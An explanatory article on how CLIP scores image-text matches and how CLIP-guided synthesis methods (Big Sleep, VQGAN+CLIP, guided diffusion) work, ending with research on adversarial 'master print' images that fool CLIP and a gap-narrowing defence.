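# CLIP-guided image synthesis and what it shows about CLIP's concepts

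## What does CLIP's score measure?

CLIP-guided image synthesis is a family of methods for making pictures from text. A program starts with an image, often random noise, and changes it in small steps to raise a score for how well it matches a written prompt. The score comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021. OpenAI built CLIP to recognise what images show, and it cannot generate images itself, but programmers and artists soon began to search for images that it scores highly. Some of the results are recognisable scenes, some contain the prompt written out as words, and some are textures that mean nothing to a person but score higher than real photographs.

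Each picture is the result of a search for a high score, so it may show what CLIP has learned about the words in the prompt. Whether it does depends on what the score measures, which in turn depends on how OpenAI trained the network.

### Two encoders and a matching task

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe CLIP as a pair of networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a short text into a vector of the same length. They trained eight versions that differ in the size and design of the image encoder. Papers on CLIP often refer to these versions by labels such as ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 and RN50x64.

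CLIP was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, the team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries were mostly common words and phrases from Wikipedia and the titles of its articles.

OpenAI first trained a network to predict an image's caption word by word, but it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, ignoring their order, learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times faster. Replacing word prediction with a matching task, in which the network only has to identify which whole text belongs to which image, made learning another four times faster. CLIP's training therefore never required it to reproduce a caption or a picture.

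The matching works through a quantity from geometry, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If $g(x)$ is the vector for image $x$ and $f(c)$ the vector for text $c$, the CLIP score is

$$s(x,c)=\frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}.$$

The score can range from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. The lengths of the vectors do not affect it.

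At each training step the encoders process a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs, and the program computes the score of every image with every text. That makes a little over a billion scores, of which 32,768 belong to true pairs. For image $i$ the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(x_i,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(x_i,c_j)/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the true caption's share of the total, so the loss falls when the true caption outscores the other 32,767. A second term does the reverse, comparing all the images in the batch against one caption, and training minimises the average of the two terms. Researchers call this a contrastive loss. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the fraction. It is learned during training and ended at 1/100, so the formula multiplies every score by 100, a factor called the logit scale, before exponentiating.

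### From scores to a decision

The same formula turns CLIP into a classifier. The user writes one text for each category, for instance "A photo of a cat.", and CLIP scores the image against all of them. A softmax, the function that already appeared inside the loss, converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(c_k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(100\,s(x,c_k))}{\sum_j \exp(100\,s(x,c_j))}.$$

Suppose a photograph scores 0.30 with "A photo of a cat." and 0.25 with "A photo of a dog." The odds in favour of the cat are $e^{30}/e^{25}=e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1. If these are the only two labels, the probability of "cat" is 99.3 per cent. The two scores correspond to angles of roughly 72.5 and 75.5 degrees, a difference of only three degrees.

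If the scores had been 0.10 and 0.05, the odds would have been the same, because the softmax odds depend only on the difference between the scores. CLIP can therefore classify an image confidently even when the image matches every label poorly. If the user offers only one label, its probability is 1 whatever the image shows. This doesn't make CLIP a worse classifier as long as the right label is on the list. Radford and colleagues report that their best model correctly classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples.

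### Why a good match scores about 0.3

One might expect a photograph and an accurate caption to score close to 1. They come nowhere near it. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, who used the ViT-B/32 version to grade image captions, found values from roughly zero to roughly 0.4 and never a negative one. (Their metric, also named CLIPScore, is the plain cosine multiplied by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. "CLIP score" here always means the plain cosine.)

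*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) reports CLIP scores for ten famous paintings against ten texts, each naming a painting's title and artist. Every painting scored highest with its own title, at 0.27 to 0.33. Wrong pairings ranged from 0.03, for *Guernica* with the title of Klimt's *The Kiss*, to 0.20. An image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with the titles, and it scored higher with the title of *The Kiss* than any of the nine wrong paintings did. The noise scored 0.28 with the text "Random noise image", as high as several of the paintings scored with their own titles. At the lower end of the scale, a somewhat higher score does not necessarily mean a better match.

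Even good matches score so low because of where the vectors lie. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two completely separate regions of their shared space, a separation they named the modality gap. To measure it, they took 5,000 captioned photographs, scaled all vectors to length 1, and found a distance of 0.82 between the average image vector and the average text vector. For comparison, two unit vectors at right angles are about 1.41 apart.

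The vectors within each region are close together. The average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts, regardless of content, so two unrelated photographs are typically closer to each other than a photograph is to its own caption. These figures also allow a rough estimate of the score for a photograph and a random caption. For unit vectors, the squared distance between the averages of two sets equals the mean cosine within the first set plus the mean cosine within the second, minus twice the mean cosine across the sets. The squared distance here is 0.67, so if all three figures come from the same CLIP model, the score should be about (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.67)/2, or 0.15. This agrees well with the scores for mismatched paintings and titles. A true match scores about twice as high, around 0.3.

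Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. First, an untrained network's outputs lie in a narrow cone, even when the input is noise, and networks with different random starting weights produce different cones. Second, training does not bring the cones together. When they shifted trained CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the contrastive loss rose at CLIP's own temperature, though at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two small models from scratch. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

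*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes this account of the causes. It reports that the gap persists in a simulated setting without the factors that earlier work had blamed, and attributes it to contrastive training itself, whether or not the data come in two modalities. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) collects other explanations, including insufficient training and flawed training data. An overview in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that a mechanistic understanding is still lacking. Encoder size also seems to matter. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrinks as the encoders grow, but accuracy does not follow the same pattern. The existence of the gap, which is what matters here, is not in dispute.

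### Ranking ordinary images, and raising a score without limit

The gap does little harm to classification or search because both work by comparing scores. True pairs still outscore false ones, as *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out, even though their similarity is far from 1. The loss doesn't force that similarity higher, because adding 0.1 to every score in a batch leaves both halves of the loss unchanged. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so training leaves their overall level largely undetermined.

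People nonetheless use the absolute score to filter data. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) assembled a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the web by discarding every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. But such thresholds do not carry over from one CLIP model to another. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the builders of DataComp, a similar collection, kept the best-scoring 30 per cent of their raw data, which put the cutoff at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

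Caption grading also compares scores across different images, and there the level of the score is informative. On a set of 17,000 expert judgements, Hessel and colleagues' metric agreed with people better than earlier metrics did, even though the earlier ones had human-written reference captions. But it was much worse at ranking two correct captions than at identifying a wrong one, which matters for image synthesis. It agreed with the human majority 99.3 per cent of the time when one of two human-written captions was wrong, but only 56.5 per cent of the time when both were correct, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

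All of this evidence concerns ordinary images that people put on the web, such as photographs and paintings. Guided synthesis instead changes an image to raise its score with one text, usually without comparing it to other texts or images. The score can rise past 0.3, which is typical for natural pictures and their captions, because the formula allows anything up to 1. The half of the training loss that compares images for a fixed text does discourage images that score highly with every caption, but only if they appear in a batch, and images that no camera or painter would produce hardly ever did. Training therefore didn't establish what a score of 0.5 means for such an image, and some meaningless images reach scores like that by exploiting the modality gap.

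### The forerunners: activation maximization and DeepDream

Changing an input to raise one output of a trained network is older than CLIP. The technique is activation maximization, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit to Erhan, Bengio and co-workers. One picks a unit of the network with activation $a(x)$, such as the output for "bell pepper", freezes the network's weights, and repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the activation:

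$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

CLIP guidance replaces $a(x)$ with the score $s(x,c)$. Each sentence defines a new output to maximise, whereas a classifier has a fixed list of them.

The best-known early results came from Google. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted it towards what an image classifier labelled "banana". This worked badly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural pictures, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. One of their networks produced dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, and they suggested that its training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm. This was an early use of a synthetic picture as evidence of what a network had learned, and the inference was plausible. In a variant, they chose a whole layer instead of a single output and amplified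 whatever it already responded to in a photograph, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. The technique's popular name comes from *DeepDream* (2015), the code they published two weeks later.

Activation maximization is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In one case described in the 2019 survey, small changes to a photograph of a school bus led a network to label it "ostrich". A search that starts from noise can fail in a similar way, producing a high-frequency pattern that looks like nothing but still strongly activates the chosen unit.

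The survey also notes that maximising the output for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to raise the output for "impala", sometimes above that for "hartebeest", because the animals look alike. The picture then lacks the features that distinguish a hartebeest. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) recommends maximising the logarithm of the softmax instead, which takes the competing classes into account. Plain CLIP guidance raises a single cosine without comparing it with those of competing classes.

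The other remedy is to restrict which pictures the search can reach. Simple ways to do this are to blur the image at each step or penalise abrupt changes between pixels. A stronger restriction is a generator prior, which is the limit on possible pictures, or the preference among them, that comes from a trained image generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) introduced it to activation maximization in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They searched over the generator's input code $h$ to maximise $a(G(h))$, so every candidate was a picture that the generator $G$ could produce. Their images looked far more natural than earlier ones. The images were best when the generator had been trained to reconstruct pictures from the features of the classifier under study, and got worse as that classifier's design differed more from the one used in training. The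 team chose its settings by how the images looked, and reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was.

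## How is a picture made by raising CLIP's score?

Nearly every form of CLIP guidance uses the same procedure as activation maximization, but raises the CLIP score instead of a unit's activation. A program keeps a list of adjustable numbers $z$, and a function $G$ turns them into a picture. At each step, the program moves $z$ a little in the direction that raises $s(G(z),c)$, the picture's score with the prompt $c$. The methods differ mainly in $z$ and $G$, which determine which pictures the search can find.

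### Deep Daze and Big Sleep

OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights on 5 January 2021. According to Charlie Snell's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the art scene that followed, people worked out within a day that CLIP could steer an image generator. Snell singles out Ryan Murdock and the artist Mario Klingemann among them.

Phil Wang, who publishes as lucidrains, turned one of Murdock's methods into a command-line program, *deep-daze*. It draws with SIREN, a small neural network that takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour. Running SIREN for every pixel gives a picture. Here $z$ is the set of SIREN's weights, which start out random. They have not been trained on photographs, so Deep Daze has no generator prior. In principle it can approximate almost any picture, although SIREN builds its output from sine waves and produces continuous shapes more readily than neighbouring pixels with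 unrelated colours.

Murdock's next method, Big Sleep, does have a generator prior. It uses BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet's photographs. BigGAN takes a latent vector, which is normally random and determines features such as pose and background, and a class vector, which normally selects one of 1,000 categories. Big Sleep searches over both vectors and can mix categories.

The search produced a wider range of images than its users expected. *Generative Search Engines* (Colton, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which Murdock co-wrote, points out that BigGAN had learned to make photorealistic hamburgers and dogs, yet the search found a fitting image for "The inside of a black hole". The search usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. In unpublished trials by other programmers, evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, was up to three times slower and gave much worse images.

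On the blog AI Weirdness, the prompt "a giraffe in the Great British Bakeoff" produced two-storey heaps of giraffe-spotted dough, although ImageNet has no giraffe category. The image for "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" kept gaining texture but still looked like a dog. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the dog may well have come from BigGAN rather than CLIP.

Many runs collapsed. The picture for the prompt "Spiderman delivering pizza" began as something like an emu, dissolved into noise, recovered into a crude Spiderman with a slice of pizza, and then turned permanently white. AI Weirdness attributes this to the search reaching extreme values. Wang's notes in lucidrains's *Big Sleep* (2021) attribute the drift into noise to BigGAN's class input, and offer a setting that limits how many classes the search may use, which makes the search more stable but narrows its range.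 BigGAN makes plausible pictures only from inputs like those it received in training, so it keeps the search's results plausible only while $z$ stays near those inputs.

Big Sleep came after DALL-E, OpenAI's own text-to-image model, although some secondary accounts, such as an article on Starlog, reverse the order. Big Sleep needs CLIP to run, and DALL-E was already public on the day OpenAI released CLIP, when Willison (2021) linked to it in *5th January 2021*. Wang's repository for Big Sleep dates from 18 January. Murdock's announcement on Twitter, which Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) cite in *GLIDE*, has an identifier that encodes the same date. Deep Daze probably came slightly earlier, since Wang introduced Big Sleep by saying that Murdock "has done it again" and listed Deep Daze as an alternative.

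### VQGAN+CLIP

Programmers soon tried other choices of $G$. Aphantasia, whose repository eps696 (2021) created on 28 February, adjusts the frequency components of an image and uses no trained generator. By Snell's account, Murdock posted pictures made with DALL-E's image decoder less than eight hours after OpenAI released it. CLIPDraw, which came a little later, moves coloured pen strokes. The most popular choice was VQGAN, which researchers in Heidelberg had published in December 2020.

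VQGAN+CLIP searches over the grid that VQGAN uses to represent a picture. VQGAN's encoder compresses the picture into a grid of vectors. VQGAN then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the result. In a widely used version, the codebook has 16,384 entries and each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a grid of 1,024 codes.

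Murdock and Katherine Crowson arrived at the combination independently. The first pictures predate April 2021, when Crowson's version became public, although Snell dates their experiments to early April. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) cites two tweets in which Murdock describes the combination, and their identifiers date them to 4 and 6 March. Murdock did not release his version, so others built on Crowson's notebook, a web page that runs code on Google's machines. By August, *List of VQGAN+CLIP Implementations*, by ljvmiranda921, listed ten programs and websites. Crowson and colleagues put total use of the commercial sites at more than 10 million runs by early 2022.

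VQGAN can produce many more pictures than BigGAN because its prior is mostly local. BigGAN's inputs describe a scene as a whole, whereas VQGAN's grid has a separate vector for each small area, and any code can be placed next to any other. VQGAN's developers trained a second network, a transformer, to produce plausible arrangements of codes, but VQGAN+CLIP leaves it out. The decoder therefore makes edges and surfaces believable, while the layout depends largely on CLIP and the random start. Crowson and colleagues found that, because of this freedom, unconstrained runs tended to produce unstructured pictures, and most of the method's other parts deal with that problem.

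### One VQGAN-CLIP run, step by step

In outline, the published algorithm looks like this:

```
target ← text vector of the prompt
z      ← VQGAN encoding of random pixels     (a grid of vectors)

repeat 400 times:
    q       ← nearest codebook entry for each cell of z
    picture ← decoder(q)
    copies  ← many random crops of the picture, each randomly
              flipped, warped, recoloured and overlaid with noise
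    d       ← mean squared angle between target and the copies' vectors
    loss    ← d + α · mean(z²)
    z       ← Adam step that lowers the loss  (learning rate 0.15)
    α       ← a slightly smaller α
```

**The codebook.** The program rounds each vector to a codebook entry, so the decoder only receives codes used in its training. The search can still arrange these codes in absurd ways, but it cannot push the decoder's inputs to extreme values, as Big Sleep does with BigGAN's inputs. A tiny change to $z$ usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so rounding makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. The program therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient at the rounded vector and applies it to the unrounded one.

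**Crops and augmentations.** Crowson and colleagues found the gradient from a single image too noisy, so they score many altered copies and average the results, which makes each step more reliable. The alterations include flips and colour shifts, since a picture of a lighthouse still shows a lighthouse after either change. Big Sleep already averaged over 128 crops. Colton and colleagues tried scoring only the whole image, which is faster, and report that it "doesn't work", though they were able to use fewer crops.

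Averaging the score over augmented copies should also make some adversarial textures harder to find. If a pattern scores highly only when its pixels are in exactly the right place, shifting and warping it lowers its average score. Patterns that still score highly after those changes can remain, whether or not a person recognises anything in them.

Crowson and colleagues also tested the augmentations one at a time. Affine changes (shifts, rotations and stretches) reduced clutter and stopped the same object from appearing several times. Perspective changes made the three-dimensional geometry more consistent, and added noise separated the foreground more clearly from the background. The researchers judged these effects from sample pictures and gave no measurements, so the evidence that each augmentation has its own effect is suggestive at best.

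**The distance.** The program does not maximise the CLIP score directly. It minimises what the paper calls the squared spherical distance between the image vector and the text vector. In *generate.py*, a script derived from Crowson's notebook, the formula for vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 is

$$d(u,v)=2\left(\arcsin\frac{\|u-v\|}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\theta^2}{2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The second step holds because two unit vectors at angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. For a single image, a smaller angle always means a higher CLIP score, so both measures rank pictures identically. They differ in how strongly they pull. The slope of $d$ with respect to the score is $-\theta/\sin\theta$, which shrinks from about 1.44 in size at a score of 0.15 to 1.21 at a score of 0.5. Over the range that matters here, then, the choice makes little difference.

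**The penalty on the latent.** Augmentations made the pictures more coherent, but patches of unwanted texture often remained. To remove them, the team added an L2 penalty, the mean of the squared numbers in the grid:

$$\text{loss}=d+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^2.$$

Every number in $z$ now adds a penalty that grows with its size. Areas where CLIP's gradient pushes in no particular direction drift towards zero, and what remains is mostly there because it improves the match. The weight $\alpha$ falls during the run, so the penalty matters most early on, when the layout forms. In side-by-side pictures for four prompts, the versions with the penalty have finer detail and look less muddy. The penalty is crude, however, because it measures only the size of the latent numbers, not what a texture looks like. An unwanted texture that raises the score enough will survive it.

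Crowson's first notebook instead kept a set of probabilities for each cell, one per codebook entry, and optimized those. The team dropped this "codebook sampling" because it was slow and tended to settle on particular codes early. The penalty would not have helped this method, since the codes were fixed before it could take effect.

The optimizer is Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each number separately. This smooths out the noise that remains after the random crops. The paper uses a learning rate of 0.15 and 400 iterations throughout, but these values aren't required. *generate.py* defaults to a learning rate of 0.1 and 500 iterations, with 32 copies per step.

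A run took a little over three minutes on a V100, a fast data-centre processor of the time, and about 16 minutes on the older K80. VQGAN and CLIP needed no further training. To edit a photograph, the user starts from the encoded photograph instead of random pixels and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Many users stopped a run halfway, painted over parts they disliked and restarted it from the result. The finished picture is then partly a person's work, which matters when using it as evidence about CLIP.

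### Guiding a diffusion model

The next generator was a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. Its developers add noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to predict the added noise. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At step $t$, the model takes the noisy picture $x_t$ and outputs the mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ of a distribution over slightly cleaner pictures, and the program draws $x_{t-1}$ from it.

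CLIP guidance shifts the mean before the draw. Nichol and colleagues write the rule with a dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is the CLIP score:

$$\hat\mu=\mu+\lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\,s(x_t,c).$$

The guidance scale $\lambda$ sets how far the picture moves along the gradient. Because the rule multiplies the gradient by $\Sigma$, the shifts are larger early on, when much of the picture is still undecided. The program adjusts the picture itself, once at each step from noise to finished image, instead of repeatedly revising a latent grid.

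*Guidance* (2022) explains the effect in terms of probability. Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier amounts to drawing pictures from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^\gamma$, where $p(x)$ is how probable the picture is under the diffusion model and $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the desired label. If the CLIP score takes the place of $\log p(y\mid x)$, this becomes

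$$p_\lambda(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x,c)}.$$

A picture that scores 0.1 higher can thus be $e^{0.1\lambda}$ times less probable under the generator's prior and still come up equally often. At $\lambda=0$ the prompt has no effect, and as $\lambda$ grows the process comes closer to a plain search for a high score. Actual programs only approximate this ideal. The prior also differs between generators. VQGAN's decoder limits which pictures are possible but weights all arrangements of codes equally, whereas a diffusion model weights every picture by its probability.

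Crowson released notebooks for CLIP-guided diffusion in 2021, and ljvmiranda921 had listed them by August. According to nerdyrodent's *CLIP-Guided-Diffusion*, they used two models trained on ImageNet pictures, one at 256 pixels and one at 512, and neither model received text or a category. Any match between the result and the prompt therefore came from CLIP, while the models made the result generally resemble ImageNet's pictures.

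There was one obvious difficulty. CLIP had learned from finished images, but for most of the process $x_t$ is full of noise. One solution is in the code of Disco Diffusion, a popular program that built on Crowson's work. In the version in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider*, a diffusion model first estimates the finished picture $\hat x_0$ from the noisy one. The program then gives CLIP a blend of the two,

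$$x_{\text{in}}=\sigma_t\,\hat x_0+(1-\sigma_t)\,x_t,$$

where the noise level $\sigma_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At the start CLIP scores little more than the estimate, and at the end it scores the actual picture, which by then has little noise left.

The remaining steps resemble VQGAN-CLIP. The program takes crops, measures their squared spherical distance to the text vector, and works back through the blend and the diffusion model to find the gradient for $x_t$. By default it uses twelve views of the whole frame and four smaller crops for the noisiest 40 per cent of the schedule, then four views and twelve crops for the rest, so that CLIP influences the composition first and the details afterwards. One penalty discourages colours outside the displayable range, and an optional one discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The program also caps the size of the gradient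 so that no single step changes the picture too much.

Nichol and colleagues trained new CLIP models on noisy images, which takes more compute than using the public CLIP. They report that the new models gave better results and needed no extra penalties or augmentations. They hypothesize that the public model's gradients are a poor guide because partly denoised pictures are unlike anything in its training data. This is consistent with how many penalties and augmentations the public model needed.

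After the 2021 notebooks, Hugging Face's *CLIP Guided Stable Diffusion* applied the same kind of guidance to a later generator that already takes text. Models that learn to draw from captions have mostly overtaken CLIP guidance. According to the *VQGAN-CLIP* page of EleutherAI, the research group that hosted much of this work, guided generators tend to give worse pictures than these models, but at a tiny fraction of the cost.

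### Prompt modifiers as changes to the target

In all these methods, the program converts the prompt into a vector, called the target, once at the start. Changing the prompt's wording changes the target but no other part of the procedure.

The best-known example is the "unreal engine trick". In spring 2021 a member of EleutherAI's online forum noticed that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for three-dimensional video games. Snell suggests that CLIP's training data contained many game images with such captions, so the phrase moves the target towards the vectors of polished computer graphics. OpenAI has not published the data, so this is only a plausible guess. People soon used other phrases in the same way, such as "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a website where professional illustrators show their work)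 and "vray" (a rendering program).

Users can also give several prompts at once, each with a weight $w_i$, and the program adds up the losses. With plain CLIP scores, this is exactly the same as using one new target. Writing $\hat g$ and $\hat f$ for image and text vectors scaled to length 1,

$$\sum_i w_i\,s(x,c_i)=\hat g(x)\cdot v,\qquad v=\sum_i w_i\,\hat f(c_i).$$

The length of $v$ does not depend on the picture, so the search is for an image vector that points the same way as $v$. The equivalence is approximate with squared angles, but close enough for the purpose.

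Two unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.5 in CLIP, an angle of 60 degrees. Adding their vectors with equal weight gives a target 30 degrees from each. Crowson and colleagues compared such sums with ordinary prompts. Adding the vectors for "A watercolor painting" and "A baseball game" gave a picture quite similar to the one for "A watercolor painting of a baseball game", and the same was true of a charcoal drawing of a farm. These are only two examples, and both combine a style with a subject. A sum is the same in any order, so it could not distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog.

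A negative prompt is a text with a negative weight. Wang's Big Sleep lets users penalise "blur" and "zoom", and *generate.py* reverses the sign of the distance for any prompt with a negative weight. Suppose the program subtracts half of one text vector from another, again with 60 degrees between them. The new target is only 30 degrees from the wanted text but at a right angle to the unwanted one. It is also further from texts in general, since its cosine with a third, unrelated text falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. Subtraction can thus move the target to a region with few or no caption vectors. Sharpening the picture is also only one way to reduce a penalty on "blur", because any change that lowers the score for that word will do so. Perhaps for this reason, *generate.py* lets the user set a distance at which the penalty stops pushing the picture away.

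Crowson and colleagues observed that users who disliked a result generally rewrote the prompt and tried again rather than changing the algorithm. Each rewrite starts a new search, and people publish the result they like best. Colton and colleagues warn that the pictures on social media therefore give too favourable an impression. When they tried prompts asking for a subject in a famous artist's style, they would have shown other people only about one in five of the images. The pictures in a gallery of CLIP-guided work have been selected twice, first by CLIP's score and then by human taste, and only the first selection is evidence about CLIP.

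## What scores highest when no image generator is used?

The simplest form of CLIP guidance leaves out the generator and adjusts the pixels directly. For a version of CLIP that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, $z$ is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the search can reach any picture of that size. It rarely finds one a person would recognise. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran the search for a range of prompts, starting from a grey square with a little noise, and the results were mostly noise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, show a similar noise-like pattern from their own search over raw pixels.

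These patterns succeed by the measure that the search uses. Croce and colleagues also ran the search with the CLIP vector of a photograph as the target instead of a text. Across 100 photographs, the finished images had an average CLIP cosine of 0.99 with their targets and still looked like noise. The team used DINO, a vision network trained on images without any text, as a held-out scorer (a second model that takes no part in the search). The average cosine between the noise and the photographs was 0.07 when measured with DINO.

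### One image for ten paintings

Freiberger and colleagues took the idea further and looked for single images that outscore real pictures on many captions at once. They called the results CLIPMasterPrints, after synthetic fingerprints that match the fingers of many people. For captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, their search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\min_{k}\,s(x,c_k).$$

At each step the program finds the caption with the lowest score and changes the picture to raise that score. If it raised the average instead, excellent matches with a few captions could make up for poor matches with the rest.

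The team minimised this loss in three ways. The most direct was gradient descent from random pixels, with 1,000 steps of the Adam optimizer. Another, projected gradient descent, starts from an existing picture and, after every step, pulls each colour value back to within 15 levels of the original, on a scale from 0 to 255. The result still resembles the original picture but has some unnatural patterning.

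Both methods need CLIP's weights to compute gradients. For an attacker who can see only the scores, the team used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that scores a batch of candidates and draws the next batch closer to the best ones. This kind of search works poorly with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the team searched over 7,056 numbers, which the decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turned into a picture. The method therefore uses a trained part of an image generator, although no diffusion takes place. The search ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or about 558,000 pictures, and its images are as unrecognisable as those from gradient descent.

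The captions were the titles and artists of the ten famous paintings discussed earlier, which each scored 0.27 to 0.33 with their own title. The image from gradient descent scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten captions. The altered picture scored 0.45 to 0.49. The evolved image scored 0.32 to 0.38, roughly level with the best-matched painting and above the others. A person would probably describe the gradient descent image as noise, but it scored only 0.24 with the text "Random noise image", less than the 0.28 for actual random noise.

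Such an image does more damage to image search than to classification. An image search ranks many pictures against one text, so the optimised image would come first for all ten titles. Freiberger and colleagues point out that someone could use this to push real results down, for censorship or advertising. Classification compares many texts against one picture. The image's scores with the ten titles are nearly equal, so the softmax spreads the probability among them, and the rounded scores give no title more than about 18 per cent.

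### Why one picture can match so many captions

It may seem odd that one picture can match ten different paintings better than the paintings themselves do, but it is possible because the text vectors lie close together. Suppose that every pair among $n$ captions has the same cosine $\rho$. The vector that does best on its worst caption then points to the middle of the group, and its cosine with each caption is

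$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

With $\rho=0.51$, the average that Liang and colleagues measured, this comes to 0.75 for ten captions and 0.71 for a thousand. An image vector in the middle of the captions would outscore every natural picture on all of them, and adding captions would hardly lower its scores. These ceilings are rough because the 0.51 comes from captions of ordinary photographs, and the titles of paintings may be more similar to each other than those captions are, or less.

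Natural pictures score far below the maximum because of the modality gap. Freiberger and colleagues hypothesised that this limit applies only to images like those CLIP saw in training, and that a search beyond them could find images closer to the texts. The score of 0.54 supports this hypothesis.

Their larger experiment used ImageNet. They used each method to make one image for 25 randomly chosen categories, then compared it with the 50 photographs from each category in ImageNet's validation set. The image from gradient descent outscored all but one of the 1,250 photographs (99.92 per cent) on the photographs' own labels. The altered picture scored below three photographs and the evolved image below 26.

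The images also scored well with labels that were not used in the search. Across the other 975 categories, they outscored 74 to 89 per cent of the photographs on average. The evolved image scored about 0.30 with its target labels and about 0.27, on average, with the rest.

Freiberger and colleagues suggest that this happens because many ImageNet labels are related in meaning. To test this, they collected more specific terms for "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", and optimised an image for half of the terms in each group. Most of the remaining terms scored only slightly lower. But the test only compares terms within a group, so it can't separate the effect of related meaning from a general rise with all captions. A general rise is expected from the geometry, since a vector in the middle of 25 captions would have a cosine of about 0.73 with each of them and 0.70 with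 an unrelated one. However, a general rise alone would have given the image for the ten paintings a score much higher than 0.24 with "Random noise image", so both effects probably contribute.

The number of target labels affects scores less than one might expect. Average scores fell somewhat as the team went from 25 labels to 100, but images they optimised for all 1,000 ImageNet labels using projected gradient descent still scored as well as or better than most of the photographs.

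The weakness appears in more than one version of CLIP. Images made for RN50x64, which has a convolutional image encoder, scored about as well as real photographs. The team also tested two later models with related training. BLIP learns to write captions as well as match them to images, and SigLIP evaluates each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. On both models, the optimised images clearly outscored the photographs.

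### Narrowing the gap

If the modality gap leaves room for these images, narrowing the gap should leave less room for them. Freiberger and colleagues computed the difference $\Delta$ between the average text vector and the average image vector, then moved every image vector by $\lambda\Delta$ towards the texts and every text vector by the same amount towards the images. They chose $\lambda=0.25$ to preserve the model's accuracy as far as possible. This halves the distance between the two averages.

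One can see why this works by multiplying out the shifted vectors:

$$(\hat g+\lambda\Delta)\cdot(\hat f-\lambda\Delta)=\hat g\cdot\hat f-\lambda\,\hat g\cdot\Delta+\text{(terms without }\hat g).$$

For a fixed text, the only new term that differs between images is $-\lambda\,\hat g\cdot\Delta$. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, the shift penalises images that lie far towards the text side, where the search had put the optimised images. For each optimised image, the table gives the share of photographs in the 25 target categories that it outscored.

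| Search method | Original model | Same image, shifted model | New image, made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% |
| Projected gradient descent from a picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolutionary search through a decoder | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

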